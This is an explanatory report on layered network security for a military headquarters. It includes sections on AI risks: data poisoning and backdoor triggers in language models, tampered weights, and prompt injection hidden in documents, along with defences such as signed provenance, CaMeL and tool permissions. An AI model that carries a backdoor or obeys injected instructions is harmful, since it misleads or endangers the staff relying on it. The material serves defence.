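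Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who runs the Pentagon's information systems agency, wants comparable checkpoints inside SIPRNet, the US military's secret-level network. Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*, reports his view that a corps commander may accept risks with data in their own area, but that "dirty data" must pass through a security appliance before it reaches the rest of SIPRNet. This would let a corps use an unvetted local source in a hurry and protect other corps if doing so proved a mistake, but the commander's own plan would still be exposed.

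### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder gets past the sign-in check with probability 0.3, past a zone boundary with probability 0.2, and past the access rules on the data with probability 0.1. If the layers are independent, so that passing one makes it no easier to pass the next, the probabilities multiply and 0.6% of attempts get through all three.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as the theft of an administrator's account, defeats all three layers at once. In the other 95% of cases, the intruder still has to beat the layers one by one.

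| Arrangement | Calculation | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.6% |
| The same, with a 5% common cause | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 | 5.6% |
| A fourth layer, passed with probability 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0006 | 5.1% |
| Three layers, with the common cause halved | 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.006 | 3.1% |

The fourth layer stops nine-tenths of the attempts that would have beaten each of the first three separately, but it lowers the overall rate of successful attacks by only half a percentage point, because an attacker with the stolen account can get through it too. Halving the risk from the stolen account lowers that rate by two and a half points. A headquarters with money for one improvement should usually look for weaknesses its layers share before buying another layer.

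Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. Even with fully independent layers, 100 independent attempts at 0.6% each succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or 45%. The effect of the common cause depends on how often it can arise. If there is a single 5% chance that the attacker has the administrator's account for the whole campaign, the figure rises only to 48%. If each attempt brings a new 5% chance, as when the attacker keeps trying to trick different administrators, success is almost certain. Real attempts are rarely independent, because attackers learn from their failures and defenders may notice them.

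Layers built by different people are not necessarily independent. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a critical program and accepting the majority answer, because they expected the versions to rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program from one specification, without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases.

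Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, while about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program, and programs from different universities failed on the same cases. Several students, for instance, forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order.

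Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their result is limited because they tested one application, with short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the most experienced programmer shared several faults with others. They concluded only that the theory may overstate the reliability of separate versions, not that such versions are useless. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli go further and argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability.

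Security layers are less likely than these programs to share a mistake, because a firewall and an access rule do different jobs. But the experiment used random test cases, while an attacker looks for the input that defeats every layer. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that layers fail independently, but it does not provide a figure that a headquarters could put into the table.

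The US Air Force's cloud platform, Cloud One, may have been exposed to a common cause of failure. It combines computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet, which may protect it if one supplier fails, but not if an attacker reaches the control plane, the software that manages the whole platform. In November 2026, sources told Reuters that hackers had broken in, and one source said they had used a software flaw to reach the control plane (The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). The platform runs scores of applications, including one that combines air defence radar feeds from across North America and another that tracks munitions at more than 200 sites. Reuters could not establish how far the intruders got or whether they took anything. The discovery led to a block on application updates, so staff could not install fixes just as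 a new batch of serious flaws became public.

The corps can look for its own control plane by checking whether any two layers share an administrator, a supplier, a server, a piece of code or a clock. In its dependency table, the sign-in service depends on two administrators. If the same two also run the firewall and the log store, one stolen account defeats three layers. Separate accounts for each job would help, especially if each has a physical key and two people must approve any change to the access rules. With these controls, though, the only administrator awake at night in a small headquarters may not have the rights to fix a fault.

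### The fiscal 2027 deadline

The Pentagon has set a deadline of the end of fiscal 2027 for all its unclassified and secret information systems to reach the target level of zero trust, with a more demanding advanced level due in fiscal 2032 (Resnick, 2025, *Zero Trust Sprint Update*). Target level consists of 91 activities, due by 30 September 2027 (Department of the Air Force, *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*). Operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers, has later dates, 2030 and 2033, which are only notional. A base's power supply may therefore lag years behind the headquarters that depends on it.

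In February 2025, the department's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. That appears to be the last department-wide figure made public. In June 2025, GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of 24 large business programs had no plan for meeting the deadline. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) also found problems at civilian agencies, where only five of 22 had fully addressed federal guidance in their plans.

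Identity is the most worrying part, because the other checks rely on it. In November 2026, the Pentagon's information systems agency was still asking companies to propose a prototype for a new department-wide identity system, which it must have ready by September 2027. According to the agency's notice, as reported by Mitchell (2026) in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, the present system is a patchwork of user directories. The part that lets people work across service boundaries suffers "severe latency", and older access rules cannot account for changing facts about a user. The agency also wants to switch systems without unscheduled downtime in any system that depends on the identity service. Ten months is a short time for all this. Meanwhile, a component could complete many of the 91 activities while still relying on a weak identity system.

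*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026), written after the Cloud One breach, cites experts who say that zero trust keeps changing and has no end state. Even full compliance would not show whether the new checks stop skilled attackers, so the checks need to be tested.

### Complexity, delay and the soldier's login

More layers mean more settings to get wrong, more machines that can fail and longer waits. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of three checks works 99% of the time and that all must work before the captain can see the bridge data. The data is unavailable for about 43 minutes a day. The fourth check, which lowered the intruder's chances by half a percentage point, adds another 14 minutes.

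Stanton told a November 2026 conference that giving a command a complex zero-trust system without training is "a dream", according to Harper. He also warned that the Pentagon cannot safely automate changes to its networks until it has simplified and standardized them, and that without automation it will not keep pace with attackers who use AI. Using a different product for every layer makes the layers somewhat more independent, but it also makes the network harder for staff to run and harder to automate.

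Security layers also burden soldiers. People who find a check too slow tend to bypass it by sharing a password, leaving a tablet unlocked or sending a grid reference on a private phone. The layer is then still part of the design but no longer protects the network. The first NGC2 tablets made such workarounds tempting because soldiers had to enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves.

The single login that replaced them is the best counterexample so far to the claim that security must slow soldiers down. A tablet can prove its identity and report which patches it has installed many times an hour in the background, without anyone having to take off a glove. The six steps of the captain's request should work the same way, so that the captain notices only the first.

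But a single login concentrates the risk. Anyone who picks up an unlocked tablet can reach everything its owner could, and every application now relies on the same sign-in service, which raises the common-cause risk in the table. The background controls have to make up for this, and the Army has said little about what they are. The corps could reduce the risk with little extra effort by requiring further checks only when a mistake would be dangerous. An engineer could read the bridge's load limit using the morning's login, but would need a PIN and a second engineer's agreement to change it.

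## Protecting the data, models and AI agents

Requiring two engineers to approve any change protects the bridge's load limit in the database, but an AI model can still misstate the limit in a summary. An AI planner gives the corps five more sources of risk: the model's training data, the file that stores the model, the documents it reads while working, any instructions hidden in those documents, and the tools it can operate. Access rules help with all five but are not enough, because a model can produce a harmful plan from data it was authorized to read.

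### Training data

Developers train a language model on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, then fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. An attacker who secretly adds doctored examples to either set can make the model less accurate or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a rare phrase. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they seldom include the trigger.

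An attacker may need few examples to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

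The attacker in this experiment could insert documents at will, whereas a real one would have to get them past the developer's filters. The largest model was small by current standards, and a military staff would notice gibberish at once. Smaller experiments tested less obvious behaviours, and in those too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In one, a model switched from English to German, and in another, a fine-tuned model obeyed harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Getting a model to put a believable error in a supply plan would be harder than causing any of these behaviours.

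The main protection is signed provenance, a record of where data came from and who has changed it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with American and allied partners, recommends three tools for this:

- A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches.
- A digital signature shows who approved a version. Anyone who revises the data signs the revision.
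- An append-only ledger records every change, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the history.

If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, NSA advises engineers to abort the run and audit the data. Hashes matter especially for web data, because some published datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace their content, in some cases for about $60.

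Provenance cannot show that data is true. A supply clerk's signature on a false stock report proves only that somebody used the clerk's key.

NSA also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples if there are few of them. Newer results make this look unreliable. Extra clean data made little difference in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*, using small models, that it can even strengthen the poison. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

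Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the lists don't show which of them goes with the German. The model tends to link the German to the task, and the effect doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German influence, so only the name can explain the German.

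A headquarters that fine-tunes a model on its own reports could create the same conditions if doctored reports from one unit were mixed into thousands of honest ones from others. Inspecting each batch separately could miss the attack, because the doctored batch may do nothing until engineers combine it with the rest. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and it required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Engineers should test the finished model as well as the data, and record which data went into which model. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text alone slowly weakened an existing backdoor.

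### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, stored in one or more large files. An intruder who alters or swaps these files can change every answer the staff receive. Some file formats can also carry code that runs when a computer loads the model.

The supplier should hash and sign the model files, and each server should verify the hash and signature before loading them. The signature should also cover the model's settings and standing instructions, since changing those can alter its behaviour as much as changing the weights. Storing the weights in a format that holds only numbers removes most of the risk from hidden code.

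These checks prove that the corps is running the model its supplier released. They don't detect a backdoor planted during training, because the supplier would have signed the model with the backdoor already in it. NSA therefore advises buyers to have developers certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but that certification covers only what the developer has found. An intruder who controls the server can also switch off the checks, so a separate machine should repeat them.

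Signatures don't prevent theft, so the corps also needs encryption and tight limits on who can copy the files. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a US bill that would require the largest AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights. They would also have to report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it, a period in which the fictional corps issues twelve plans.

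### Documents fetched while the model works

The assistant searches the data layer for facts that its weights do not contain, such as this morning's fuel stocks, and reads whatever it finds. This method is called retrieval. A false or outdated document can therefore make an answer wrong even when the model is sound. The assistant can also combine records to reveal a secret that the person asking is not authorized to know.

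To limit the first problem, each document should carry its origin, time and a signature, and the assistant should show the officer which documents it used. The software can reject stock figures older than 24 hours, the limit in the corps's dependency table. To limit the second, the assistant should search only with the access rights of the officer who is asking. The NSA adds that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input.

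Classifying a summary at the highest level of any of its sources is a simple rule, but it can restrict too much. One secret sentence among forty patrol reports makes the whole summary secret, and the corps may then be unable to send it to an ally who needs it. The rule also doesn't protect unclassified records that reveal a secret when combined.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. If a captured document or an ally's report contains a sentence written as an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It could make the model leave a report out of a summary or, if it has tools, send data to the wrong place. The attacker only needs a way to get the model to read a document, which doesn't require an account on the network.

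Developers can train models to distinguish instructions from data, or run software that looks for suspicious text. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) points out that neither gives a firm guarantee. Developers can instead design the system so that untrusted text cannot determine its next action.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is one such design. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts: a privileged model that plans, a quarantined model that reads, and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that carries out the plan. A supply officer might, for example, ask the assistant to find the armoured brigade's fuel state and send it to the brigade's supply captain.

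1. The privileged model sees the officer's request but not the contents of any report. It writes a short program: fetch the latest stock report, extract the fuel figure, look up the captain in the staff directory, send the figure.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the report.
3. The quarantined model reads the report and returns the figure. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
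4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. Before sending, it checks that policy allows data from this report to go to this address.

An instruction in the report to copy the figure to somebody else has no effect on the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the instruction. If the officer had asked the assistant to use an address given in the report, the interpreter would label the address as coming from an untrusted source and could block the message.

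Debenedetti and colleagues tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. That seems a worthwhile trade-off for routine staff work, but the figures may not hold for military planning, where the tasks and the attackers are different.

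The loss is probably greatest for tasks whose next step depends on what a document contains. An officer in a headquarters might naturally ask the system to "read the overnight reports and deal with anything urgent", but the privileged model cannot write the program for that in advance. The officer has to read the reports, or a summary of them, and make a new request. CaMeL also does not protect against false information. If the report gives the wrong fuel figure, the interpreter will still send that figure to the right captain.

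An assistant that saves notes between requests gives attackers another opening, because a hidden instruction can stay in a note until a later task. *SPA* (2026) extends the separation to this case. It completes the whole plan before any tool runs and labels saved results so that untrusted material is still treated as untrusted in later requests. In its tests, strong enforcement made the agent less useful.

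### Tools an agent may operate

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by searching a database, saving a file or sending a message. A mistake or a hidden instruction can therefore cause a harmful action as well as a bad answer. Each agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and ordinary software outside the model should enforce them. Telling the model not to send orders is not enough, because other text may override that instruction.

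For the corps's assistant, the permissions might be:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read stocks, positions and weather | Yes, from a read-only copy, with the asking officer's rights |
| Save a draft plan | Yes, in one folder |
| Change a stock figure or a load limit | No |
| Send an order to a brigade | Only after an officer confirms that exact order |
| Contact an address outside the corps | No |
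| Change its own instructions or permissions | No |

The read-only copy follows a practice from industry. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US civilian cyber agency and its partners in six other countries, advises plant operators to push data out to an AI system instead of giving the system a standing connection into the control network. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no path back to the plant's equipment. A headquarters can easily do the same for an assistant that only reads and drafts. The practice helps less with an agent that updates records, because the agent needs write access to them.

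An agent with minimum permissions can still do harm within its job. For example, an assistant that may only draft plans can draft a bad one. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can both read secret reports and send messages can leak the reports. The corps could split these jobs between two agents, but that would slow the process and add another set of permissions to maintain.

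In May 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published their first joint guidance on AI agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Under the guidance, agents should never have broad access to sensitive data or critical systems and should be used only for low-risk tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out using an agent to draft a river-crossing plan from secret reports. Yet the military uses of AI examined in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) included agents, and the Pentagon's January strategy emphasises speed. A workable compromise is to let an agent draft sensitive plans but not carry them out.

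### US military requirements

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write rules for most of these risks. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law in December 2025, gave the department 180 days to adopt an AI security policy covering threats including model tampering, prompt injection and supply chain attacks. A report to Congress on current practice and its gaps was due by 31 August 2026.

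U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for companies that develop, store or host AI for the Department of Defense. It defines AI to include model weights and training data. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering and theft, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. The department must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in development.

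It is not clear whether the framework is finished. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Binders won’t stop bullets* noted that the mid-June deadline for a first status report had passed and that the framework's content was still an open question. The law also requires the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' security. On 13 July, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that scheme, due to start in November, while it looks for ways to cut paperwork (Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*). The suspension does not cover the first phase, in which contractors assess themselves (SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). For now, a corps should probably write the protections it needs into its own contracts. CISA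 suggests useful contract terms for plant operators, including the right to switch off AI features and to run the product without a constant link to the vendor's cloud.

### A false stock report

A fuel depot near the river shows how these protections work together (all figures are illustrative). At midnight the depot holds 90,000 litres. By 06:00 it has issued 30,000 and received none, so it holds 60,000, but an intruder using the supply clerk's account reports 180,000. The armoured brigade needs 120,000 litres for the crossing, so a plan based on the false report would leave it with half the fuel it needs.

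| Check | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, because the intruder has the clerk's key |
| Range | Plausible, because the depot's tanks can hold 200,000 litres |
| Separation of instructions from data | Nothing, because the report contains only a number |
| Stock balance | The depot would have needed a delivery of 120,000 litres, or twelve tankers of 10,000 each |
| Own-positions feed | No tanker has been near the depot since midnight |

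The last two checks catch the lie together. The software holds the figure back, and an officer radios the depot, where a soldier measures the tank with a dipstick. CISA recommends the same approach to plant operators, who can check an AI system's output against a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading, or what they can see and hear. The approach works well for fuel, which somebody can measure, but nobody can check a report about the enemy's intentions by measuring them directly.

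Now suppose that many of the tankers have no working tracker, so the position software fills the gaps from the supply database, placing tankers at the depot whenever a clerk records a delivery. The intruder enters a false delivery of 120,000 litres, and twelve tankers appear on the map. The stock balance is now correct and the two feeds agree, so the assistant may tell the staff that position data confirms the delivery. But the delivery record and the tanker positions both come from the supply database, which the intruder controls.

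To prevent this, the staff have to trace each feed back to the person or instrument that made the observation. The software should mark filled-in positions and not count them as confirmation. NSA advises developers using web data to trust an item only if it appears on many sites, but this calls for the same caution because websites often copy one another. Taking the majority answer from several AI models has the same weakness if they are all given the same false report.

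A patient intruder could also falsify reports by smaller amounts. If the balance check ignores discrepancies of up to 3,000 litres, and the intruder adds that much to every six-hourly report, the error reaches 36,000 litres in three days. Measuring the tank once a day would limit the error to 12,000 litres. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from natural drift, and sudden ones from an attack. That is a reasonable first guess, but an intruder who knows the rule can make changes gradually so that they look like drift.

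A stricter check produces more false alarms. Suppose 40 units report every six hours, making 1,600 reports in ten days, of which one is a deliberate lie. If the check catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest reports, the staff can expect about 32 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in 37 is real. The officer handling them may well be in the habit of dismissing alarms by the time the real one comes.

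### The officer who confirms the order

The last layer is usually an officer who reads the plan and confirms it before any order leaves the system, as commanders did in the Army's targeting trials. This step is valuable because it prevents the AI system from issuing an order by itself, but it does not guarantee that the officer will catch everything the other layers missed.

Experiments on automation give good reason to doubt that human reviewers will reliably catch an AI system's errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people working without an aid on the same events. Some users also followed wrong advice even though reliable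 instruments contradicted it. The laboratory task was far simpler than planning a river crossing, so the percentages do not carry over to a headquarters. However, the participants had correct information on display, which an officer reading an AI summary may not have.

CISA recommends keeping humans involved in decisions, but warns that operators who rely on AI can miss problems that the AI fails to detect and can lose the skills they need to work without it. Human review can still work if the reviewer has another way of knowing what is happening. The operators of the smaller Polish heat plant kept the heat on after an attacker stopped their turbine, but a stopped turbine is easier to notice than a false fuel figure, which looks like any other figure.

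Officers also have little time to check each order. If a plan contains 120 orders and an officer has an hour to review them, each gets 30 seconds. The software could pick out the ten that would do the most harm if wrong, such as those that send tanks over a bridge or leave a unit with little fuel, and the officer could spend six minutes on each. Fixed rules should make that selection, because a compromised AI assistant could leave a dangerous order off the list.

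For the same reason, the confirmation screen should show the exact order that will go out, with the source and age of each important figure. Ordinary software should generate the screen without using the assistant's summary. Any later change to the order should cancel the confirmation. For the few most dangerous orders, the officer should also have to enter something learned outside the network, such as the dipstick reading from the depot. This usually requires a radio call, and a headquarters hiding from drones cannot make many of those.

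## Getting early warning of an attack

A supply officer who knows that an intruder is in the network will radio the depot to check a fuel figure that looked fine the day before. But a warning helps only if it leaves time for an action the staff have already prepared, so warnings differ mainly in how much time they leave.

| Warning | Time it gives | Example | What the corps can do |
|---|---|---|---|
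| Strategic warning: intelligence that an adversary is preparing | Weeks or months | An ally learns that hackers are studying the corps's software vendors | Close unused accounts, end vendor access nobody needs, test backups, print the manual kit |
| Sector warning: signs of an attack on other organisations | Hours to days | A power company reports the network addresses an intruder used | Search its own logs for them, block them, fix the flaw, change exposed passwords |
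| Internal alarm: a sensor inside the network | Minutes | Somebody tries an account that no one should use | Lock the account, quarantine the application, recheck the plan |

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a strategic warning. It advised organisations, especially those with offices or suppliers in the Middle East, to review their security because of the conflict there, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's bulletin *Cyber security* (2026). A general warning like this mostly justifies steps that are easy or worth taking anyway, because nobody can keep 400 people on alert for months. Cutting outside connections in stages is far more demanding and needs its own plan.

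On 7 April 2026, CISA and its partners issued a sector warning that hackers linked to Iran were attacking small industrial computers that owners had left reachable from the internet. Akin's *Iran Conflict Spurs CISA Warning for US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that some victims had already suffered disruption and financial losses. The warning came too late for them, but it gave everyone else a list of traces to look for and instructions to limit internet access to the devices.

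Sector warnings occasionally arrive before an attack has any victims. Dragos (2025), which sells monitoring for industrial networks, told Congress that it had analysed the PIPEDREAM malware with the NSA and a third party before anyone used it against its targets. CISA and the electricity industry's information centre then alerted operators.

A warning can lose most of its value through delays in sharing it and acting on it. Suppose a partner learns of an intruder 48 hours before the intruder reaches the corps. Clearing the report for release takes 20 hours, and getting it to the right analyst takes 6. The staff then need 4 hours to decide what to do and 12 to change everyone's passwords, which leaves 6 hours before the intruder arrives. Another day's delay in clearing the report would make the warning useless. The commander has little control over how long clearance takes, but can save the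 staff's 4 hours by deciding beforehand which reports trigger a password change and who may order it.

### Signatures, anomalies and decoy accounts

Signature detection is one of three main ways that sensors inside the network produce alarms. It compares each event with descriptions of known attacks, such as the hash of a malicious file. It is quick and efficient but has difficulty with attacks that nobody has described yet. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) discusses a large test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which the detection rates of signature systems fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. A more general signature catches more variants of an attack but also flags more harmless events.

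Anomaly detection flags behaviour that is unusual for a particular user or machine. For example, it would flag a weather application that starts requesting fuel data at 03:00 when it has never done so before. This method can catch new attacks and people misusing valid accounts. However, much unusual behaviour is innocent, and a patient attacker can increase hostile activity slowly enough that the system comes to classify it as normal.

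A decoy credential is a username and password that no real person or program uses. The corps might create an account called "backup-admin", give it no access to anything, and leave its password in a settings file where an intruder would look. Nobody has a legitimate reason to try the account, so any attempt is worth investigating at once. (Wider deception, with whole false servers and plans, is a form of active defence.)

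Decoy credentials produce few false alarms, but they work only if the intruder tries one. Suppose an intruder finds 20 administrator accounts, 5 of them decoys, and tries 3 at random. The chance of hitting at least one decoy is 1 − (15 × 14 × 13)/(20 × 19 × 18), or 60%. With only 2 decoys among the 20, it is 28%. An intruder who checks when each account last signed in may avoid the decoys, so staff have to make them look used. Decoys also can't detect an intruder who already has a working account and doesn't try any others.

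### The base-rate problem

Suppose the corps's network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are hostile, and its sensors flag 90% of hostile events and only 0.1% of innocent ones. The sensors would then produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the corps needs 35 analysts on duty at all times for a headquarters with 400 users.

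The cause is the base rate, the share of all events that are hostile. It is one in 100,000 here, so even a tiny error rate on the innocent events swamps the true alarms. The share of alarms that are true is:

true alarms ÷ all alarms = (100 × 0.9) ÷ (100 × 0.9 + 9,999,900 × 0.001) = 0.9%

| Sensor performance | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
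| Perfect detection, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% detection, 0.01% false-alarm rate | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% detection, 0.0009% false-alarm rate | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Detecting every attack would barely increase the share of alarms that are true. For half the alarms to be true, the corps would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.0009%, less than a hundredth of the original rate.

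Axelsson made this argument with a much smaller network of a few dozen users, which produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, about 58% of alarms would be true. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be true, even with perfect detection. In published tests, the best signature systems came close to meeting his requirements, but the false-alarm rates of anomaly systems were several orders of magnitude too high.

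Those tests are more than 25 years old, and Axelsson admitted that his base rate was an assumption. He also had no experiments on how many false alarms a security analyst will tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships led him to think that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. His arithmetic still holds, and the base rate may well have fallen, because computers now log far more. Erbacher and colleagues argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should study false alarms as closely as true ones. A headquarters could do this by checking each week which innocent activity set off the most alarms, then changing either the rule or the activity.

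### Reducing the alarms to a readable list

One remedy is to require two different signals before alerting a person. Suppose a second sensor catches 80% of the hostile events that the first one flags, and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the first one's false alarms. The corps then gets 72 true alarms and 10 false ones, but misses 18 more events than it would with the first sensor alone. This result depends on the sensors making their mistakes independently. If a routine software update tends to set off both, so that the second sensor confirms 5% of the first one's false alarms, there are 500 false alarms and only about one alarm in eight is true. Shared causes weaken layers of protection in the same way.

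It also helps to count intruders instead of events. If all 100 hostile events come from one person, the sensors need to catch only one of them. A setting so strict that it catches only 5% of hostile events would still have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one if detections were independent, and it would produce far fewer false alarms. But if the intruder uses the same undetectable trick every time, the sensors will miss all 100 events.

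Some alarms can also wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detection system useless. For the corps, the wait should depend on what the intruder could damage in the meantime.

The dependency table can supply that order. Suppose the sign-in service, the bridge database and the screen that releases orders account for 2% of all events. An intruder who wants to change the plan must go through them, so 40 of the 100 hostile events happen there. On these systems, the same sensors now produce 36 true alarms and 200 false ones. About one in seven is real, and a single analyst post, staffed around the clock, can check them all. The other 9,850 or so alarms go to software that groups them and to analysts with time to spare. An intruder who stays on unimportant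 machines will go undetected longer, but that is a reasonable tradeoff as long as the map of vital systems is right.

The map also has to include everything. One witness told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing about a pipeline company that thought all its network connections were in one room. Investigators who went through its internet bills found more than 10,000 unprotected connections.

### Four civilian warning schemes

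US electricity companies share threat data through the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which the industry's information centre, the E-ISAC, runs with the Department of Energy. Members pay a fee and install a device that collects data on their office networks' traffic, according to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026). Analysts compare the data across companies and with government intelligence, then report to members. The guide describes CRISP as providing "near real-time visibility", but doesn't state how long a member waits between a detection and a warning. A separate service sends indicators of attack straight into members' security software.

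The E-ISAC's chief executive told Congress that CRISP's participants serve more than 90% of US electricity customers (*Testimony of Michael Ball*, 2025), but many small utilities do not take part. CRISP's devices monitor office networks, not the operational technology that runs the grid. The best published evidence that CRISP helps is that it began reporting on the Chinese group Volt Typhoon in October 2022, seven months before the public heard of the group.

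CISA's CyberSentry covers fewer organisations, only a few dozen companies, but monitors them in more depth. CISA places its own sensors, free of charge, in the office and industrial networks of volunteers that run important infrastructure. Its analysts compare the sensor data with government information, tell the owner about any concern and can help hunt for an intruder in real time, according to CISA's *CyberSentry Program*.

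CyberSentry's best-documented success came in 2022. Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described it at the same hearing as Dragos. CISA had asked the laboratory to find subtle beaconing, in which a device regularly contacts a server outside the network. Researchers ran samples of beaconing malware in a test network, saw what existing tools missed, and built a more sensitive detector that also gave far fewer false alarms. Almost at once, it picked up a Chinese-made security camera on a company's industrial network. Most CyberSentry participants had such cameras, often under other brand names, and some participants had hundreds. Some cameras were sending what looked like encrypted video to suspected hostile servers overseas. CISA then published instructions that let any company search for the cameras. The laboratory gave no figures for the false alarms and has an interest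 in the programme's success, but the finding is specific and others could check it.

A contract problem later showed that sensors are of little use without analysts. Livermore's agreement expired on 20 July 2025, and its analysts legally had to stop looking at the data while the sensors kept collecting it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that other teams were still reviewing the data and that CISA called the programme "fully operational". The proposed fiscal 2027 budget would cut CyberSentry by 75%, according to a later Cybersecurity Dive article. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA is reviewing all its services over the coming year as it rebuilds after staff cuts.

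The NCSC's Early Warning service requires much less of its users. Any UK organisation can register for free. The NCSC checks feeds of malicious activity and security weaknesses, including some that are not available elsewhere, and emails alerts tailored to the details the organisation has provided (Jerroms' *Could Early Warning from NCSC Help Your Defences Against Cyber Threats?* (2026) gives a short description). The service is easy to join because it needs no sensor inside the network, but it can warn only about what is visible from outside. Ministers have asked the heads of Britain's largest listed companies to sign up, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Public evidence that the alerts have stopped attacks is hard to find.

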